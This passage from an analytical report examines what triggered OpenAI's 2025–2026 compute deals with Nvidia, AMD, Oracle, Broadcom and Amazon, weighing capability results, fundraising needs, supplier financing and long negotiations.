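Altman said OpenAI sees models a year or two in advance, so he could have based the June contract on unpublished early results for a model due in 2027. Outsiders don't know what he saw or when, so they could attribute any deal to a private result. Testing the idea would require dated internal documents, such as a board paper that recommended a larger order because of a particular experiment.

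Other companies' spending plans give some indirect evidence that a research breakthrough did not trigger OpenAI's commitments. Leading AI companies often reach similar results within months of each other. If research in mid-2025 had shown that much more compute was worth buying, other companies would probably have found this out too, and their spending plans should have jumped. The plans of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta rose gradually, and Alphabet attributed its July increase to demand from cloud customers. OpenAI could have had a breakthrough that nobody else knew about, but any such lead did not last, because by April 2026 Anthropic had announced a more powerful model than OpenAI's.

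OpenAI's leaders seem to have long believed that they would need a lot of compute. Brockman told Goldman that the company was already considering $10 billion of hardware in 2017. In the same interview, he said "The fundamental bet is that AGI is possible" and that he saw "no bend in the scaling laws". Peter Hoeschele, who leads the Stargate team, recalled asking in about 2022 how much compute OpenAI would need, and said Brockman had always argued for building at large scale.

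A belief that dates from 2017 can explain why OpenAI kept wanting more compute, and without it OpenAI would have signed almost none of these deals. But the belief was just as strong in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI bought little, so it doesn't explain the timing. No public result fits as the trigger for a large deal. Private results may have triggered some, but this is unproven.

### Fundraising

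OpenAI needed outside money all year. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported a cash burn of nearly $8 billion for 2025, and Ma wrote that a charge in Microsoft's accounts implied OpenAI had lost $12 billion in one quarter. A loss can be much larger than the cash a company spends because it includes changes in the value of assets and debts. Newcomer wrote that OpenAI's deals would require a "nearly constant supply of new capital", mostly to build data centers.

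Some of the deals would bring in capital, while others only added to OpenAI's costs. Stargate was supposed to bring in money from SoftBank and MGX. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion, about a fifth of the cost of the deal's 10 GW, and reportedly discussed guaranteeing loans for OpenAI's own data centers, according to Goldman. AMD offered shares worth about $34 billion. The Microsoft agreement helped indirectly, because OpenAI needed it to complete the recapitalization and receive $20 billion of its SoftBank funding.

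The Oracle, Broadcom and Amazon deals brought OpenAI no investment. Under their March contract, CoreWeave gave OpenAI $350 million of stock, about 3% of the contract's value.

The deals that would bring OpenAI the most money were also the least binding. OpenAI never signed a final contract for the original Nvidia plan, and it could stop after buying one of AMD's six gigawatts. It did sign about $610 billion of cloud contracts, which brought it almost no direct funding. It would have had little reason to sign these if it had wanted only to raise money, so it evidently wanted the compute as well.

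Neither the need for money nor the shortage of chips explains the timing, because both were constant. But suppliers became willing to do more for OpenAI during the year. Huang came to see that Nvidia could invest in OpenAI directly, and the jump in Oracle's market value in September gave other suppliers a reason to want a deal. Within a month of that jump, OpenAI had announced its agreements with Nvidia and AMD.

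The history of the Nvidia talks slightly weakens this explanation. Jin reported that Nvidia first approached OpenAI soon after the Stargate launch and offered to help it raise money for data centers. So OpenAI had a willing partner early in the year and still did not reach a deal. Nvidia later proposed investing its own cash, which may have been what OpenAI was waiting for. The reason the first talks stalled isn't publicly known.

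In November 2025, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, which invested nothing in OpenAI. In February 2026, the two companies added $100 billion to the contract, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it subject to conditions, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*. The second purchase was more than two and a half times as large as the first. The supplier was the same, but OpenAI had grown in those months, so the investment may not be the whole reason for the increase.

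Broadcom is the main exception, because it offered neither cash nor shares for its 10 GW deal. The companies had not settled the financing when they announced the deal, though Gardizy wrote in *OpenAI’s AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag* (2026) that they had presented it as a done deal. At the estimated price of $35 billion per gigawatt, the $18 billion in that title would pay for only about half a gigawatt of chips. If the companies had trouble financing that much, the 10 GW figure was mostly an ambition.

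Supplier financing is thus the best-supported trigger for the Nvidia and AMD deals, which make up 16 of the 30 GW in Altman's total. It also helps explain why OpenAI rented capacity from Oracle instead of building its own. It explains little about the Broadcom deal, and the November Amazon contract had more to do with Microsoft's new terms.

### Long talks, linked causes and chosen dates

These comparisons assume the eleven deals were separate decisions, which may be wrong. By the spring, OpenAI was in talks with Oracle and Broadcom, had heard Nvidia's first proposal, and was discussing chips with AMD. Its leaders may have decided once, perhaps in late 2024, to secure as much compute as they could. The order of the deals would then show only how long each negotiation took. In August, SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, blamed Stargate's delays on long talks and decisions about locations,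 the Cyprus Mail (2025) reported. OpenAI's executives said they had reviewed 700 to 800 possible locations since January, according to a CNBC report that Newsio reprinted.

If the commitments all came from a single early decision, the original cause is more likely to have been capability or competition, because OpenAI's revenue was small then and most of its suppliers had not yet offered money. Outsiders would also have to explain one event instead of eleven, and would know almost nothing about when it happened.

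The candidate triggers also grew at similar rates. Between late 2024 and late 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity grew 3.2-fold, its revenue run rate a little over 3.3-fold, and its valuation 3.2-fold, from $157 billion to $500 billion. The stated compute total grew 2.8-fold. Comparing only the start and end of the year could therefore support any of these triggers as the cause.

These factors also help cause one another. Friar describes a cycle in which compute improves the models, better models attract users, users bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. Investors and suppliers speed up the cycle by providing money before the revenue arrives. A better model could therefore have led to the Nvidia deal by increasing revenue and making OpenAI a more attractive investment, even if nobody in the negotiations mentioned the model. In that case, capability would be the underlying cause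 of the deal, though supplier finance would still explain its timing.

OpenAI and its partners timed several announcements around other events, such as Trump's inauguration and the Abilene presentation. Altman and Huang were also able to brief Trump on the Nvidia plan during his state visit to Britain, days before they announced it.

Announcement dates can suggest the wrong trigger. OpenAI confirmed the Oracle deal three days after the Olympiad result, but Oracle had disclosed the contract weeks earlier.
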